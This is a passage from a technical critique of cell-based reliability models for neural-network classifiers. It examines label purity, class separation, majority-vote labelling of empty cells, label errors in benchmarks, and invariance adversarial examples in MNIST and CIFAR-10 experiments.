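Zhao and colleagues calculate confidence bounds that account for uncertainty in λ and in the operational probabilities but include no term for impurity. For their points in a unit square, they report a pmi estimate of 0.004891 and a 97.5% upper bound of 0.004899, a margin of 0.000008. With 62,500 cells, the average cell has an operational probability of 0.000016, so one such cell with an impurity of one half could use up the entire margin.

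### What smaller cells achieve

Halving the example cell gives two cells with an operational probability of 0.1 each. The right half, from 0.55 to 0.6, is pure, but the left half still contains the boundary at 0.53. If the left half's seed is at its centre, 0.525, its label is A, and B inputs make up 40% of it. Q falls from 0.06 to 0.04, even though the left half is less pure than the original cell. A classifier that switches from A to B at 0.55 has a constant output within each half and a measured error of 0, but adds 0.04 to pmi. If the seed were at 0.54 instead, the left half would have the label B and an impurity of 0.6, and Q would still be 0.06.

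Suppose an engineer keeps halving whichever cell contains the boundary and always takes the label from its centre:

| Mixed cell | Operational probability | Label | Impurity q | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.2 | B | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 to 0.55 | 0.1 | A | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 0.525 to 0.55 | 0.05 | B | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| 0.525 to 0.5375 | 0.025 | B | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| 0.525 to 0.53125 | 0.0125 | A | 0.2 | 0.0025 |

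One of the halvings does not reduce Q, but Q still shrinks overall because it can never exceed half of the mixed cell's operational probability. Q never reaches zero because the boundary lies three tenths of the way across the original cell, where repeated halving never places an edge. Placing an edge at 0.53 would make every cell pure, but an engineer would have to know the boundary already, and would then have little need for a classifier.

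With more dimensions, a boundary passes through many cells. In a unit square with 250 × 250 cells, a straight boundary parallel to one side and running between the grid lines passes through 250 of them, or 0.4% of the area. If inputs are at least as common there as elsewhere, mixed cells carry at least 0.4% of the operational probability. That is close to the pmi estimate of 0.49% that Zhao and colleagues give for a grid of this size. Halving the cell width halves the share on the boundary but requires four times as many cells, or 1,024 times as many in ten dimensions. This assumes that inputs in use occur right up to the boundary. If the classes leave a gap wider than a cell, no cell contains inputs of both classes, and Q is 0 as long as the cells have the right labels.

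## The separation of classes as a reason to believe in single-label cells

The reliability models rely on such a gap between the classes. They take the idea from Yang and colleagues, who call classes r-separated if any two examples with different true labels lie at least 2r apart. Zhao and colleagues and Dong and colleagues argue from this property to label purity in three steps:

1. Classes are r-separated in "any real-world classification problems".
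2. Engineers can estimate r well enough from the data they already have.
3. If a cell's radius is smaller than r, the inputs in it "share a single ground truth label".

The third step is to compare the size of a cell with the distance between classes. In the L-infinity norm, any two inputs in a cell of radius ε are at most 2ε apart. If ε is smaller than r, they are less than 2r apart, so they cannot have different true labels.

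For the first step, both groups argue that inputs with "physical meanings" should keep the same true label over some small distance r. For example, a red traffic light is still red if a few pixels get slightly brighter. They expect r to differ between applications and treat a small r as a sign of a hard task. They also concede that r is difficult to estimate, and Dong and colleagues mention noise and a shortage of data as sources of error. Both groups propose to keep re-estimating r as labelled data arrive, including during operation, and to redraw the cells when r changes significantly.

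Physical meaning does not guarantee a useful r. For temperature, the hospital's rule puts 37.999 and 38.000 degrees in different classes, and temperatures with different labels can be arbitrarily close, so r is 0. If the thermometer shows only one decimal place, the closest readings with different labels are 0.1 apart and r is 0.05, but a cell with a radius smaller than that holds a single reading. Similarly, two different digital images differ by at least one brightness step somewhere, so r is positive unless the same image occurs with two labels. The models require an r large enough for a cell to hold many images, and physical meaning does not establish how large r is.

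Dong and colleagues faced a harder case with an underwater robot that recognises pipes, barrels and other objects, because some of its images show several objects at once. They suggest labelling such an image by its dominant object, for example the one with the largest bounding box. Under that rule, the label changes from pipe to barrel when the barrel's box becomes larger than the pipe's, although the images just before and after may be nearly identical. For simplicity, they removed images with several labels before estimating r, so the estimate does not cover all the images the robot's camera produces.

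### The measured distances

Yang and colleagues wanted to know whether a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust. For every training image in four collections, they searched for the nearest training image with a different label. The collections were CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs in nine classes). The table shows the smallest of these distances in each collection, with pixel values from 0 to 1, alongside the radius that researchers usually use to test robustness there.

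| Collection | Minimum distance (2r) | r | Usual radius | 2r ÷ radius | r ÷ radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.1 | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.031 | 6.8 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.031 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.005 | 36 | 18 |

The distances from test images to training images with a different label were slightly larger, with minimums of 0.812, 0.220, 0.110 and 0.224.

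Both reliability papers give r as normally 3 to 7 times the usual radius. Yang and colleagues give that range for the whole distance, 2r, and it fits three of the four collections. For those three, r is only 1.5 to 3.7 times the radius. The mistake is easy to make because r has two meanings in this literature. *OCCAM* (Ding, Xu and Lakshmanan, 2025) cites the same definition but uses r for the whole distance.

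The third step still holds after the correction, though with half the margin, because r still exceeds the usual radius everywhere. But the cell models use larger radii. In their image experiments, Dong and colleagues correctly halve the distances, then choose a radius of 0.300 for MNIST, where r is 0.369, and 0.100 for CIFAR-10, where r is 0.106. These are about three times the usual radii and take up most of the measured margin. A radius of 0.100 lets each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image change by up to 25 of its 255 steps.

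Yang and colleagues excluded some images to get these minimums. In SVHN, one image appears twice, labelled once as a one and once as a five, and another image labelled as a one lies very close to a five. They judge that second image's label to be plainly wrong. In Restricted ImageNet, three images appear twice, each labelled once as a cat and once as a dog, and two more training images are very noisy. These are a handful of images among 73,257 in SVHN and 257,748 in Restricted ImageNet, and excluding them is reasonable when the question is whether accurate and robust classifiers can exist. The exclusions matter more for the cell model, because a single duplicate under two labels makes the minimum distance 0, and then no cell radius is smaller than r.

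Ding and colleagues looked for such duplicates in other collections. They found 4 among 40,000 images in Tiny ImageNet, 3 among 20,000 in CIFAR-100, 8 among 40,000 in ImageNet-1K, and none in CIFAR-10. They conclude that standard collections are clean enough to justify assuming separation. That is fair for their purpose of choosing, for each image, the adequate classifier that needs the least computation. But the nonzero rates are 1 to 2 in 10,000, as large as the probability of misclassification per input (pmi) that a demanding application might allow. The search also misses wrong or doubtful labels on images that appear only once.

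### From the sample to the inputs in use

Adding examples to a sample can lower its minimum distance but never raise it. If the labels are right, the r measured in a sample is therefore an upper limit on the true r. Suppose inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the true label changes at 0.5, so the true r is 0. With 100 random examples, the two closest examples with different labels are about 0.02 apart on average, and with 10,000 they are about 0.0002 apart. An engineer would measure a positive r both times, and its size would depend only on the number of examples.

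Zhao and colleagues saw a similar difference between two artificial data sets. The sparse set had an r of 0.0044 and the dense set had an r of 0.0020. They attribute the smaller r to the denser data.

The separation also depends on the choice of classes. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, repeated the measurements and got nearly the same minimum for CIFAR-10, 0.211. For CIFAR-100, which sorts similar photographs into a hundred classes instead of ten, they report 0.067. That figure must exclude duplicates like those Ding and colleagues found. Even without them, r is only 0.034, barely above the usual radius and a third of the radius Dong and colleagues used for CIFAR-10.

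Yang and colleagues treat this step more carefully than the papers that build on their work. They write that their measurements do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the underlying distribution. Images from different classes may come close together as the data grow without limit, but Yang and colleagues infer from the test sets that such images are rare.

None of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images lies within 0.212 of a training image with a different label. If the test images were random draws from the operational profile, an engineer could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 inputs in use would be that close to a training image with a different label. This bound is informative when the target for pmi is 1 in 100, but too weak when it is 1 in 10,000. It also concerns only distances to training images, so it does not cover conflicts in the many cells that contain no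 training image. Benchmarks are also seldom random draws from an operational profile, and Yang and colleagues themselves warn that curated benchmarks "may lead to a false sense of security".

Re-estimating r during operation corrects an overestimate only after someone has labelled an input that contradicts it. Until then, the reported pmi depends on cells that were too large. The engineer must also judge each new close pair. If she dismisses it as noise, r doesn't change, but if she accepts it, r may fall to almost nothing. Yang and colleagues could make that judgement by looking at a few odd images, but in a safety assessment it determines whether the cells are valid.

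### From the examples to the rest of the cell

Even a correct r would describe only the distances between inputs that occur. Most points in a cell are inputs that nobody has collected, and the measurements contain little evidence about them.

Yang and colleagues assigned labels at random and remeasured the minimum distance between images with different labels. It fell from 0.737 to 0.231 for MNIST and from 0.212 to 0.125 for CIFAR-10. They correctly take this drop as evidence that images of different classes are farther apart than images of the same class. But even with random labels, r for CIFAR-10, which is half the minimum distance, is 0.0625, twice the usual radius. By the separation argument, a cell of radius 0.05 would therefore count as single-label even though the labels were random.

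The distances are large mainly because of how they are measured. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Vock and colleagues, 2022) points out that high values are to be expected, because the measure takes the largest difference across all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image. One very different pixel is enough to put two photographs far apart. With random labels, the average CIFAR-10 image is 0.476 from the nearest image with a different label. Nine images in ten have a different random label, so the nearest image of any kind must be about as far away. A ball of radius 0.1 around a typical seed therefore contains no other CIFAR-10 image that could confirm or contradict the seed's label.

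At distances large enough to include other images, closeness is poor evidence that two images share a label. Park and colleagues gave each test image the label of its nearest training image, using the same measure of distance. This rule was wrong 82% of the time on CIFAR-10, where random guessing among the ten classes would be wrong 90% of the time. On MNIST it was wrong 21% of the time. They conclude that separation is not enough for accuracy, because an image can be far from every other class but even farther from its own.

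A change of one or two brightness steps is still unlikely to turn a picture of a dog into a picture of a cat, because people cannot see the change. This reason weakens as the radius grows. Measured separation was supposed to justify the larger radii, where people may see a difference.

Yang and colleagues prove that if classes are r-separated, a classifier that picks the class with the nearest member gives every input within distance r of a seed example that seed's label, because each such input is within r of the seed's class and at least r from every other class. The cell models require the seed's label to be the true label of all these inputs. The proof does not establish this, because it does not depend on the true labels of unseen inputs.

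Classes can be separated by a positive distance r only if there is a gap between them where no input ever occurs. Suppose instead that every point in a square has one of two true labels and both labels occur. On a straight line from a point of one class to a point of the other, the label must change somewhere. Points of the two classes lie arbitrarily close together around that change, so r is 0.

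Zhao and colleagues' method assigns some probability to that strip. To estimate the operational profile, they place a bell curve on each data point and add the curves up. A bell curve never reaches zero, so every cell receives some probability, and they assume that all inputs within a cell are equally likely. Under that profile any point in the square can occur, which contradicts the assumption of a positive r. Yang and colleagues use the same reasoning against another group's theoretical example, whose classes they say are not r-separated because bell curves extend without end. The contradiction may do little harm if the strip receives very little probability.

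### The example with 250 × 250 cells

Zhao and colleagues used points in a unit square from a public challenge by Siemens Mobility. Each point belongs to one of two classes, which could stand for red and green traffic lights. Zhao and colleagues describe computing the minimum distance between points with different labels, report an r of 0.004013, and choose cells with sides of 0.004, which gives 250 × 250 cells.

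The figure 0.004013 could be the minimum distance between points with different labels or half of it. It is probably half, because Siedel and colleagues, who obtained the data from the reliability group, report a minimum distance of 0.008026 and an r of 0.004013. Either way, points with different labels are more than 0.004 apart, while points in the same cell are at most 0.004 apart, so no cell can contain two observed points with different labels. If the minimum distance is 0.008026, observed points in two touching cells must also share a label.

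Finding no mixed cells in this data set is therefore no evidence that every cell has a single true label. The engineer chose the cell size to produce that result, and the same procedure would produce it wherever the true boundary ran. Zhao and colleagues expect cross-boundary cells to be very rare if the estimate of r is accurate, but testing this would require labelled points that were not used to choose the cell size. Siedel and colleagues describe the cells' labels as "conflict free", which is true of the observed points. The data set has 4,674 labelled points, so at least 57,826 of the 62,500 cells, or 93%, contain none and must get their label in some other way.

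If inputs occur right up to a true boundary that crosses the square, at least 250 cells are mixed, whether or not the data show it, unless the boundary follows the grid lines. If the operational profile is uniform and the boundary splits each of those cells evenly, the bound on the model's error is

Q = 250 ÷ 62,500 × ½ = 0.002.

The reported pmi is 0.0049, so the true value could lie anywhere from 0.0029 to 0.0069.

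A uniform profile probably understates the problem, since the boundary runs through the densest part of the estimated profile. Weighting by that profile raises the average error, which means that the cells where the classifier errs are about 1.6 times as probable as the average cell. If the mixed cells are as probable as those cells, Q is about 0.0033, or two thirds of the reported pmi.

Even that would not explain the gap of 0.013 between the reported pmi and the classifier's test error. With a uniform profile and even splits, accounting for the gap would take more than 1,600 mixed cells, over six times the minimum. Only a very winding boundary could pass through that many.

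### When the classes really are apart

All of these figures assume that inputs occur next to the boundary, so they do not apply if an empty strip wider than a cell separates the classes. Comparing the measured minimum distance with the distance that touching classes would produce can help an engineer tell which case applies.

For n points spread evenly over the unit square, with classes that meet along a straight line from side to side, the expected number of pairs with different labels closer than a small distance d is about n²d³. With 4,674 points:

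| Distance d | Expected pairs with different labels closer than d |
|---|---|
| 0.004013 | 1.4 |
| 0.008026 | 11 |

If the minimum distance is 0.004013, the data look as they would if the classes touched. If it is 0.008026, touching classes would be a poor explanation, because we would then expect about 11 closer pairs and there are none. The larger value is the more probable reading, so the data suggest that the classes are separated, or at least that inputs are sparser near the boundary. This comparison is only a rough guide because the real points are not spread evenly, but unlike the search for mixed cells, it could have produced evidence against purity.

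The estimated profile cannot show such a strip. The width parameter of its bell curves is 0.2, fifty times the side of a cell, so the curves on either side of a narrow gap overlap and fill it in. If the gap is real, the model assigns probability to inputs that never occur, and the classifier's errors on them make the estimated pmi too high.

Whether a gap exists between classes depends on the task. When classes are ranges of a continuous quantity, as with fevers, the urgency levels of a wheel fault or the decision to brake, inputs can fall arbitrarily close to the threshold on both sides, so r will keep shrinking towards zero as more data is added. In contrast, Gourdeau gives photographs of boats and dogs as an example of classes with a margin between them. Cells smaller than that margin may well have a single label for all the inputs that matter to pmi.

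## How a cell is given its true label

Even if every cell has a single true label, someone must still find out which label it is. Labelled data answer this for only a small part of the input space. In the example with 250 × 250 cells, at least 93% of the cells contain no labelled point. Zhao and colleagues and Dong and colleagues therefore sort cells into three types:

| Type | Labelled points in the cell | Label of the cell | Error probability λ |
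|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | one or more, all with the same label | the label of those points | share of sampled inputs with a different output |
| Empty | none | the classifier's most common output on random inputs from the cell | share of sampled inputs with a different output |
| Cross-boundary | two or more, with different labels | none | 1 |

A cell easily qualifies as normal. If the 4,674 points in the example were scattered evenly at random, about 96% of the cells containing data would hold just one point, so they would have no conflicting labels.

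### The vote in an empty cell

Suppose an engineer draws 1,000 random inputs from an empty cell, and the classifier outputs "red" for 970 of them and "green" for 30. The majority vote makes "red" the cell's label, so the estimated error λ is 0.03. That estimate is right if the true label is "red", but if it is "green", the classifier is wrong on 97% of the sampled inputs. With two classes, the estimated error of an empty cell cannot exceed 0.5, because the less common output makes up at most half of the sample.

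The worst case is a classifier that is constant and wrong. All 1,000 outputs are "red", the vote returns "red", and the estimated error is 0 although the true error is 1. The estimated variance is also 0. Zhao and colleagues compute it from n samples as

variance of λ = sum of (I − λ)² ÷ [n(n − 1)],

where I is 1 for an output that differs from the cell's label and 0 otherwise. Here λ and every I are 0, so the variance is 0 for any n.

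This zero carries over to the confidence bound for the whole model. The cell's contribution to the total variance is

λ² × variance of Op + Op² × variance of λ + variance of λ × variance of Op,

where Op is the cell's operational probability. Each term contains λ or its variance, so all three are 0. The cell adds nothing to the estimated probability of misclassification per input (pmi) or to the margin above it, even if Op itself is very uncertain. A cell where the classifier is constant and right gives exactly the same numbers.

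Both groups use astuteness instead of plain robustness to rule out the classifier that answers "dog" to everything. In an empty cell, that classifier still passes, because "dog" wins the vote for the cell's label and every output matches it. In his overview of probabilistic robustness, Zhao defines a global measure as the probability that a randomly perturbed input gets the same output as the original, and he equates this with the "reliability" of the cell models. That is inaccurate for normal cells, whose labels come from data, but close to what the models calculate for empty ones.

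### Better than random guessing

To exclude wrong votes, both groups assume that the classifier is more accurate than random guessing "in any given cell". In a pure cell with constant output, accuracy is either 0 or 1. Random guessing among k classes has an accuracy of 1/k, so assuming that the classifier does better in such a cell means assuming the conclusion, that it is right on every input.

When the output varies within a pure cell and there are only two classes, assuming that the classifier beats random guessing is enough to make the vote right, because an accuracy above 1/2 means that the true label is the most common output. With ten classes, however, a classifier could output "truck", the true label, for 20% of a cell and "car" for the other 80%. Its accuracy of 0.2 beats the 0.1 of random guessing, but the vote returns "car", so the estimated error is 0.2 while the true error is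 0.8. The vote therefore needs the stronger assumption that the true label is the most common output in every empty cell.

Zhao and colleagues argue that if the classifier performs fairly well overall, misclassifications in an empty cell should be relatively rare. But a classifier that is right on 98% of inputs could be wrong throughout a set of cells that together hold 2% of the operational probability. Robustness makes this pattern more likely, because a classifier with constant output in a pure cell is either right or wrong on the whole cell. The vote would still return the right label for most inputs, but it would return the wrong one in the cells whose errors the model is supposed to count.

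The results for three sets of points in a unit square look as they would if this had happened:

| Data | Test error | Estimated pmi | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 0.0180 | 0.0049 | 0.0131 |
| Artificial, sparse | 0.0800 | 0.0083 | 0.0717 |
| Artificial, dense | 0.0079 | 0.0052 | 0.0027 |

Zhao and colleagues say the averages over cells are lower than the test errors because these classifiers are robust. The classifiers may be robust, but a robust classifier that gets 8% of its inputs wrong has a pmi of 0.08, not 0.008. Empty cells with the wrong label could account for the difference, since each one with a constant output lowers the estimate by its full operational probability. For the sparse data, such cells would have to hold about 7% of the operational probability, or roughly 4,500 of the 62,500 cells if all cells were equally probable. The averages and test errors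 agree more closely on the dense data, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the larger amount of data. That is also consistent with mislabeled empty cells, though chance and the smoothing of the profile may also contribute.

### Human labels for failure regions

Both groups acknowledge that the assumption is strong if the input space contains "failure regions" where the classifier does worse than random labelling. They propose developing a way to detect such regions and paying people to label inputs there.

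Detection is the difficult part because the model cannot distinguish a cell that is constant and wrong from one that is constant and right. Without a detector, someone would have to label an input from every empty cell, which in the example means at least 57,826 labels. That is almost twice the number needed to support a pmi below 1 in 10,000 by direct testing, which would take about 30,000 labels if no errors were found. Labelling the most probable cells first would reduce the labelling effort. An engineer could also assign every empty cell an error of 1, as the models do for cross-boundary cells, but with a uniform operational profile this would raise the estimated pmi above 0.92.

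Dong and colleagues expect most empty cells to stay empty, because few small cells contain a physically plausible image and even fewer contain one that a given application could produce. A wrong label does no harm in a cell that never receives an input. But an empty cell can still have a relatively high estimated probability. Zhao and colleagues compressed each MNIST image of a handwritten digit to eight numbers, divided the compressed space into cells and evaluated the 170,000 most probable ones. MNIST has only 70,000 images, so at least 100,000 of those cells contained none.

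Dong and colleagues avoid empty cells in their image experiments by centring every region on an example from the data. They compress the image, reconstruct it, and take the pixel ball around the reconstruction. Every region then has a seed with a label, but the estimate covers only the surroundings of collected examples. The label comes from the original image, so the reconstruction must still show the same object. For the underwater robot, they compressed images of 196,608 numbers to eight numbers. They report that the reconstructions keep the essential features of the objects and blur the background.

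### Mixed cells that the data do not reveal

Charging an error of 1 is certainly conservative for a cell known to contain two true labels, since no error probability can be higher. However, the rule applies only when labelled points in the cell disagree. If a share q of a cell's inputs has a second label, the probability that n random labelled points from the cell all agree is

(1 − q)ⁿ + qⁿ.

With one point, this probability is 1. For q = 0.1, it is still 0.59 with five points, and an engineer would need 29 points to have a 95% chance of seeing both labels.

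The cells in the example have far fewer points, 0.075 on average. If a true boundary split 250 of them evenly, the expected number of cells with points on both sides would be about 0.3, or about 0.8 if those cells held 1.6 times as many points as the average cell. Zhao and colleagues chose the cell size in a way that left no such cells, so the model assigned no cell an error of 1. Undetected mixed cells get a label from their few points or from the vote, like any other cell.

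Dong and colleagues expect more cross-boundary cells to appear as labelled data arrive from operation. Some of these may be pure cells with one mislabelled example. The model would then assign an error of 1 to a cell where the classifier may be entirely right.

### Seeds with the wrong label

If the mislabelled example is the only one in its cell, the whole cell gets the wrong label. Suppose a cell has an operational probability of 0.002, every input in it shows a dog, and its only seed is labelled "cat". A classifier that outputs "dog" throughout the cell makes no errors there, but the model adds 0.002 to its pmi. A classifier that outputs "cat" throughout is always wrong there, but the model adds 0. If the target for pmi is 0.001, this one label is enough to fail a perfect classifier or hide errors amounting to twice the target. In an ordinary test with 10,000 examples, the same mistake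 would change the measured error rate by only 0.0001.

Labeling mistakes are common in standard test sets. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten test sets and showed flagged examples to five paid workers each. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. The error rate averaged 3.3% across the ten sets, and was 0.15% for MNIST, 0.54% for CIFAR-10, 5.83% for ImageNet and 10.12% for QuickDraw, a collection of sketches. These are minimum figures because nobody checked the labels the algorithm had not flagged.

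More thorough checks found more errors. Trained annotators labelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images from scratch for *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), which found about 12% of the original labels wrong. Guo's *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) puts the rate at 11.1% using these annotations and at 15.7% using an earlier relabelling. The two sets of annotations agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of the images. For CIFAR-10, Guo counts a label as wrong if another class gets the most votes from about 50 human votes, which gives an error rate of 0.8%.

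Volkov and colleagues also found that 3.8% of the ImageNet images show no object from the 1,000 classes. A classifier that must choose one of those classes is wrong on such an image whatever it outputs, but under the model its output is right if it matches the recorded label.

If label errors are no more common in probable cells than in improbable ones, an error rate of 0.8% among seeds can shift the estimated pmi by up to about 0.008. That is small compared with the estimated pmi of 0.23 for the CIFAR-10 classifier that Zhao and colleagues assessed, but large for a classifier whose pmi must stay below 0.001.

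The shift can go in either direction, depending on how often the classifier repeats the wrong label. In Guo's figures, the output of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, differs from the recorded label on about 25 of every 100 ImageNet images, and 7 of those 25 labels are wrong. About 11 of the 100 labels are wrong in total, so the classifier's output matches the wrong label on roughly the other 4. A cell model that used these images as seeds would count those 4 outputs as correct. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks reproduce systematic label errors more than smaller ones do, so a cell model may count more of a larger network's errors as correct.

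### The test oracle problem

Software engineers faced the same difficulty long before neural networks became common. A test oracle is a procedure that distinguishes a program's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues compare test oracles with an imaginary "ground truth" oracle that is always right. They call a test oracle sound if it accepts only what the ground truth oracle would also accept.

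The majority vote is a test oracle built from the program under test. In a cell with constant output, it accepts every output, so it is sound there only if every output is correct. Nobody can establish that without already knowing whether the classifier is right. Both reliability papers make the connection to test oracles and list building an accurate one among the unsolved difficulties of their approach. Dong and colleagues say that the separation of classes partly solves the problem. That separation can justify extending a known label to the rest of a cell, but the known label has to come from another source.

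One alternative is to label the cell by a vote among other classifiers. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) describes the older version of this idea, the pseudo-oracle, in which testers run several programs written to the same specification and compare their outputs. This avoids judging a program by its own output, but different programs can make the same mistake. In Guo's results, none of 66 image classifiers gave the correct class for any of 204 ImageNet images that show a single object and are correctly labelled, so no vote among them could have found it.

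Disagreement between models is more useful for deciding which labels people should check. Volkov and colleagues report an earlier study of difficult images on which the language model GPT-4o disagreed with trained annotators. The annotators accepted or incorporated the model's answer in about half the cases and kept their own in the rest.

For some tasks, the label can be determined from later events. Salako and Muhammad use a rule to label the right decision for their driving monitor, which they fix in advance and apply without using the monitor's score. Under this rule, intervening is right if continuing with the planned manoeuvre would break a stated safety condition. If neither the decision nor a later intervention changes what happens next, the car's later recordings show whether the condition was broken.

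Barr and colleagues conclude that where no adequate automatic oracle exists, the final source of the true label is a person, who may need information from outside the input. For example, one ImageNet photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, a snake that non-experts find almost identical. Volkov and colleagues confirmed the correction by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

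## Experiments in which the true label changes inside a robust region

Robustness tests usually assign a seed's label to every input near it. In a few experiments, researchers asked people to label the nearby inputs, and some of their labels differed from the seed's even though the classifier's output stayed the same.

An input of this kind is called an invariance adversarial example. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues introduced the idea in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), using an image classifier that can run backwards. For each photograph, the network computes 1,000 class scores, which determine its output, and many other numbers that do not affect it. The researchers combined the class scores of one photograph with the other numbers from a second and ran the network backwards to produce an image. This image looked like the second photograph but had exactly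 the same class scores as the first.

Such an image can be very far from the first photograph, so it is no evidence about small cells. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) therefore limited the distance in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. Without a limit, invariance adversarial examples are trivial to find, because any 3 that a classifier mistakes for an 8 is one for every 8 the classifier labels correctly. The same five researchers also published a fuller study, with Tramèr as first author.

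### How a classifier can miss a change that people see

Almost every pixel in an MNIST image of a handwritten digit is either black (0) or white (1). Suppose a classifier rounds each pixel to 0 or 1 before doing anything else. A black pixel that rises to 0.4 rounds back to 0, and a white pixel that falls to 0.6 rounds back to 1. So if an image is purely black and white, changing each pixel by up to 0.4 cannot alter the output, however the rest of the classifier works.

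People, however, can see a stroke of brightness 0.4 on a black background. Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) show two images that people read as different digits but that become identical after rounding. The classifier has to give both the same label, so it is wrong about at least one.

### The altered digits

Tramèr and colleagues looked for small changes that would make people read a different digit. For each of 100 random test images, their algorithm took training images of other digits and rotated, shifted, sheared and resized them slightly to line them up with the test image. It picked the closest match and moved each pixel of the test image towards it, by at most 0.3 in one version and 0.4 in another. If the test image showed a 1, the algorithm always moved it towards a 7 or a 4. One of the researchers also altered 50 random test images by hand, in an editor that enforced the same limits.

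Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. All forty gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered images, and more than 90% agreed on the other two, so any disagreement about altered images came from the alterations. Tramèr and colleagues counted a label as changed only if at least 70% of the evaluators agreed on the same new digit.

| Method | Label changed at radius 0.3 | Label changed at radius 0.4 |
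|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 21% | 37% |
| By hand | 26% | 88% |

The jump in the last row probably comes from contrast. At radius 0.3, an editor can dim an old stroke to 0.7 and draw a new one at 0.3, so the old digit still stands out. At radius 0.4, the two strokes have brightness 0.6 and 0.4, and it is much harder to see which is brighter.

These rates are lower bounds on the share of seeds with a mixed region around them. When the algorithm failed to change a label, a better search might have succeeded, as the hand-made images at radius 0.4 suggest.

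### A valid proof and wrong outputs

Zhang, Chen and colleagues had trained a digit classifier in 2019 and proved that, for 87% of the MNIST test images, it outputs the test label everywhere within a radius of 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues ran it on their altered images at that radius:

| Altered images | Output matches the original label | Output matches the label people gave |
|---|---|---|
| 100 made by the algorithm | 96% | 63% |
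| 50 made by hand | not reported | 12% |

The paper's introduction gives 60% instead of 63%. Either way, on at least 33 of the 100 images, the classifier kept the original label while people saw something else, because at most 63 of the 96 outputs that match the original label can also match the label people gave. On the hand-made images, the classifier did about as well as random guessing among ten digits.

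Tramèr and colleagues accept that the proof is mathematically correct. It shows that the output is constant and equals the seed's label, and the tests support this. But the premise of label purity fails, since people gave a new label to 88% of the hand-made images. Any classifier that kept the original label on all of them could therefore score at most 12%. Proving robustness for more seeds at this radius would only make such errors more certain.

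### Why training for robustness made the errors more common

The usual way to make a classifier robust is adversarial training, in which engineers alter the training images to fool the classifier and train it to output the original labels anyway. If an alteration has changed what people see, this teaches the classifier the wrong answer. Tramèr and colleagues compared several classifiers on the images whose label had changed. Here are four of them, at radius 0.3:

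| Classifier | Keeps the original label under attack | Agrees with people when the label has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0% | 33% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% |
| Adversarial training at 0.3 | 92% | 0% |

ABS and Binary-ABS compare an image with a learned model of each digit, and Binary-ABS first turns each pixel black or white. The last column is based on a few dozen images at most, so the difference between 33% and 14% means little. The zeros are stronger evidence, since the two most robust classifiers missed every change of digit.

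Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of classifiers at radii from 0 to 0.4. The larger the training radius, the less often the classifier agreed with people about the altered digits. Some of these classifiers missed more label changes at a given radius without becoming robust at that radius. One trained at radius 0.2 missed more label changes at radius 0.3 than the ordinary classifier did, yet it kept the original label under attack on only 6% of images at that radius.

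Such classifiers still read ordinary test digits well. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to overly robust features in the data, which predict the label in the data set and withstand large changes but do not determine what the image shows. For example, the number of pixels brighter than one half helps to identify an 8 in MNIST, and changes of 0.4 barely affect it. This count would presumably be a poor guide outside MNIST, since anyone can write a thin 8 or a thick 1.

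They make the point precisely with an artificial task. Each input has a feature x₁, equal to +½ or −½, whose sign is the true label. A second feature x₂ is +1 or −1 and has the same sign as x₁ in, say, 99% of the cleaned-up data that engineers use for training and testing. A classifier that uses only x₂ is right on 99% of the test data, and no change smaller than 1 can alter its output. But a change to x₁ slightly larger than ½ can flip its sign, and with it the true label, without affecting the output.

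In the wider population that the clean data came from, x₂ might match the label only 50.5% of the time. If the operational profile resembles that population, the classifier is wrong on almost half of all inputs, even though nobody has altered them.

Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, repeated part of the experiment with a small network and the hand-made digits. Adversarial training raised the network's accuracy on attacked images from 0% to 88.9%, but lowered its agreement with people on the hand-made digits from 80.0% to 57.9%. Training on both kinds of altered image gave 79% accuracy on the attacked images and 71% agreement on the hand-made digits.

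That compromise required human labels for 500 altered training images, which ten people supplied. When Rauter and colleagues instead used labels assigned by the algorithm, agreement with people fell below 30%. They conclude that the algorithm does not label its own images correctly. Correcting a classifier's excessive invariance therefore requires the human labeling that the cell model is meant to avoid.

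### Attacked photographs that no longer show their original class

The digits might be a special case, since a stroke or two separates one from another. But Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that the true label also changed in some CIFAR-10 photographs, at the much smaller radius of 8/255, or 0.031. They had trained the most robust classifier for that benchmark at the time, which still misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under attack. They had also estimated from many training runs that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, even with unlimited computing power, and wanted to know why.

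Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked images. The three people then labelled the originals and scored about 25 percentage points higher. If they had also labelled correctly every image that the classifier got right, their average accuracy over the full test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

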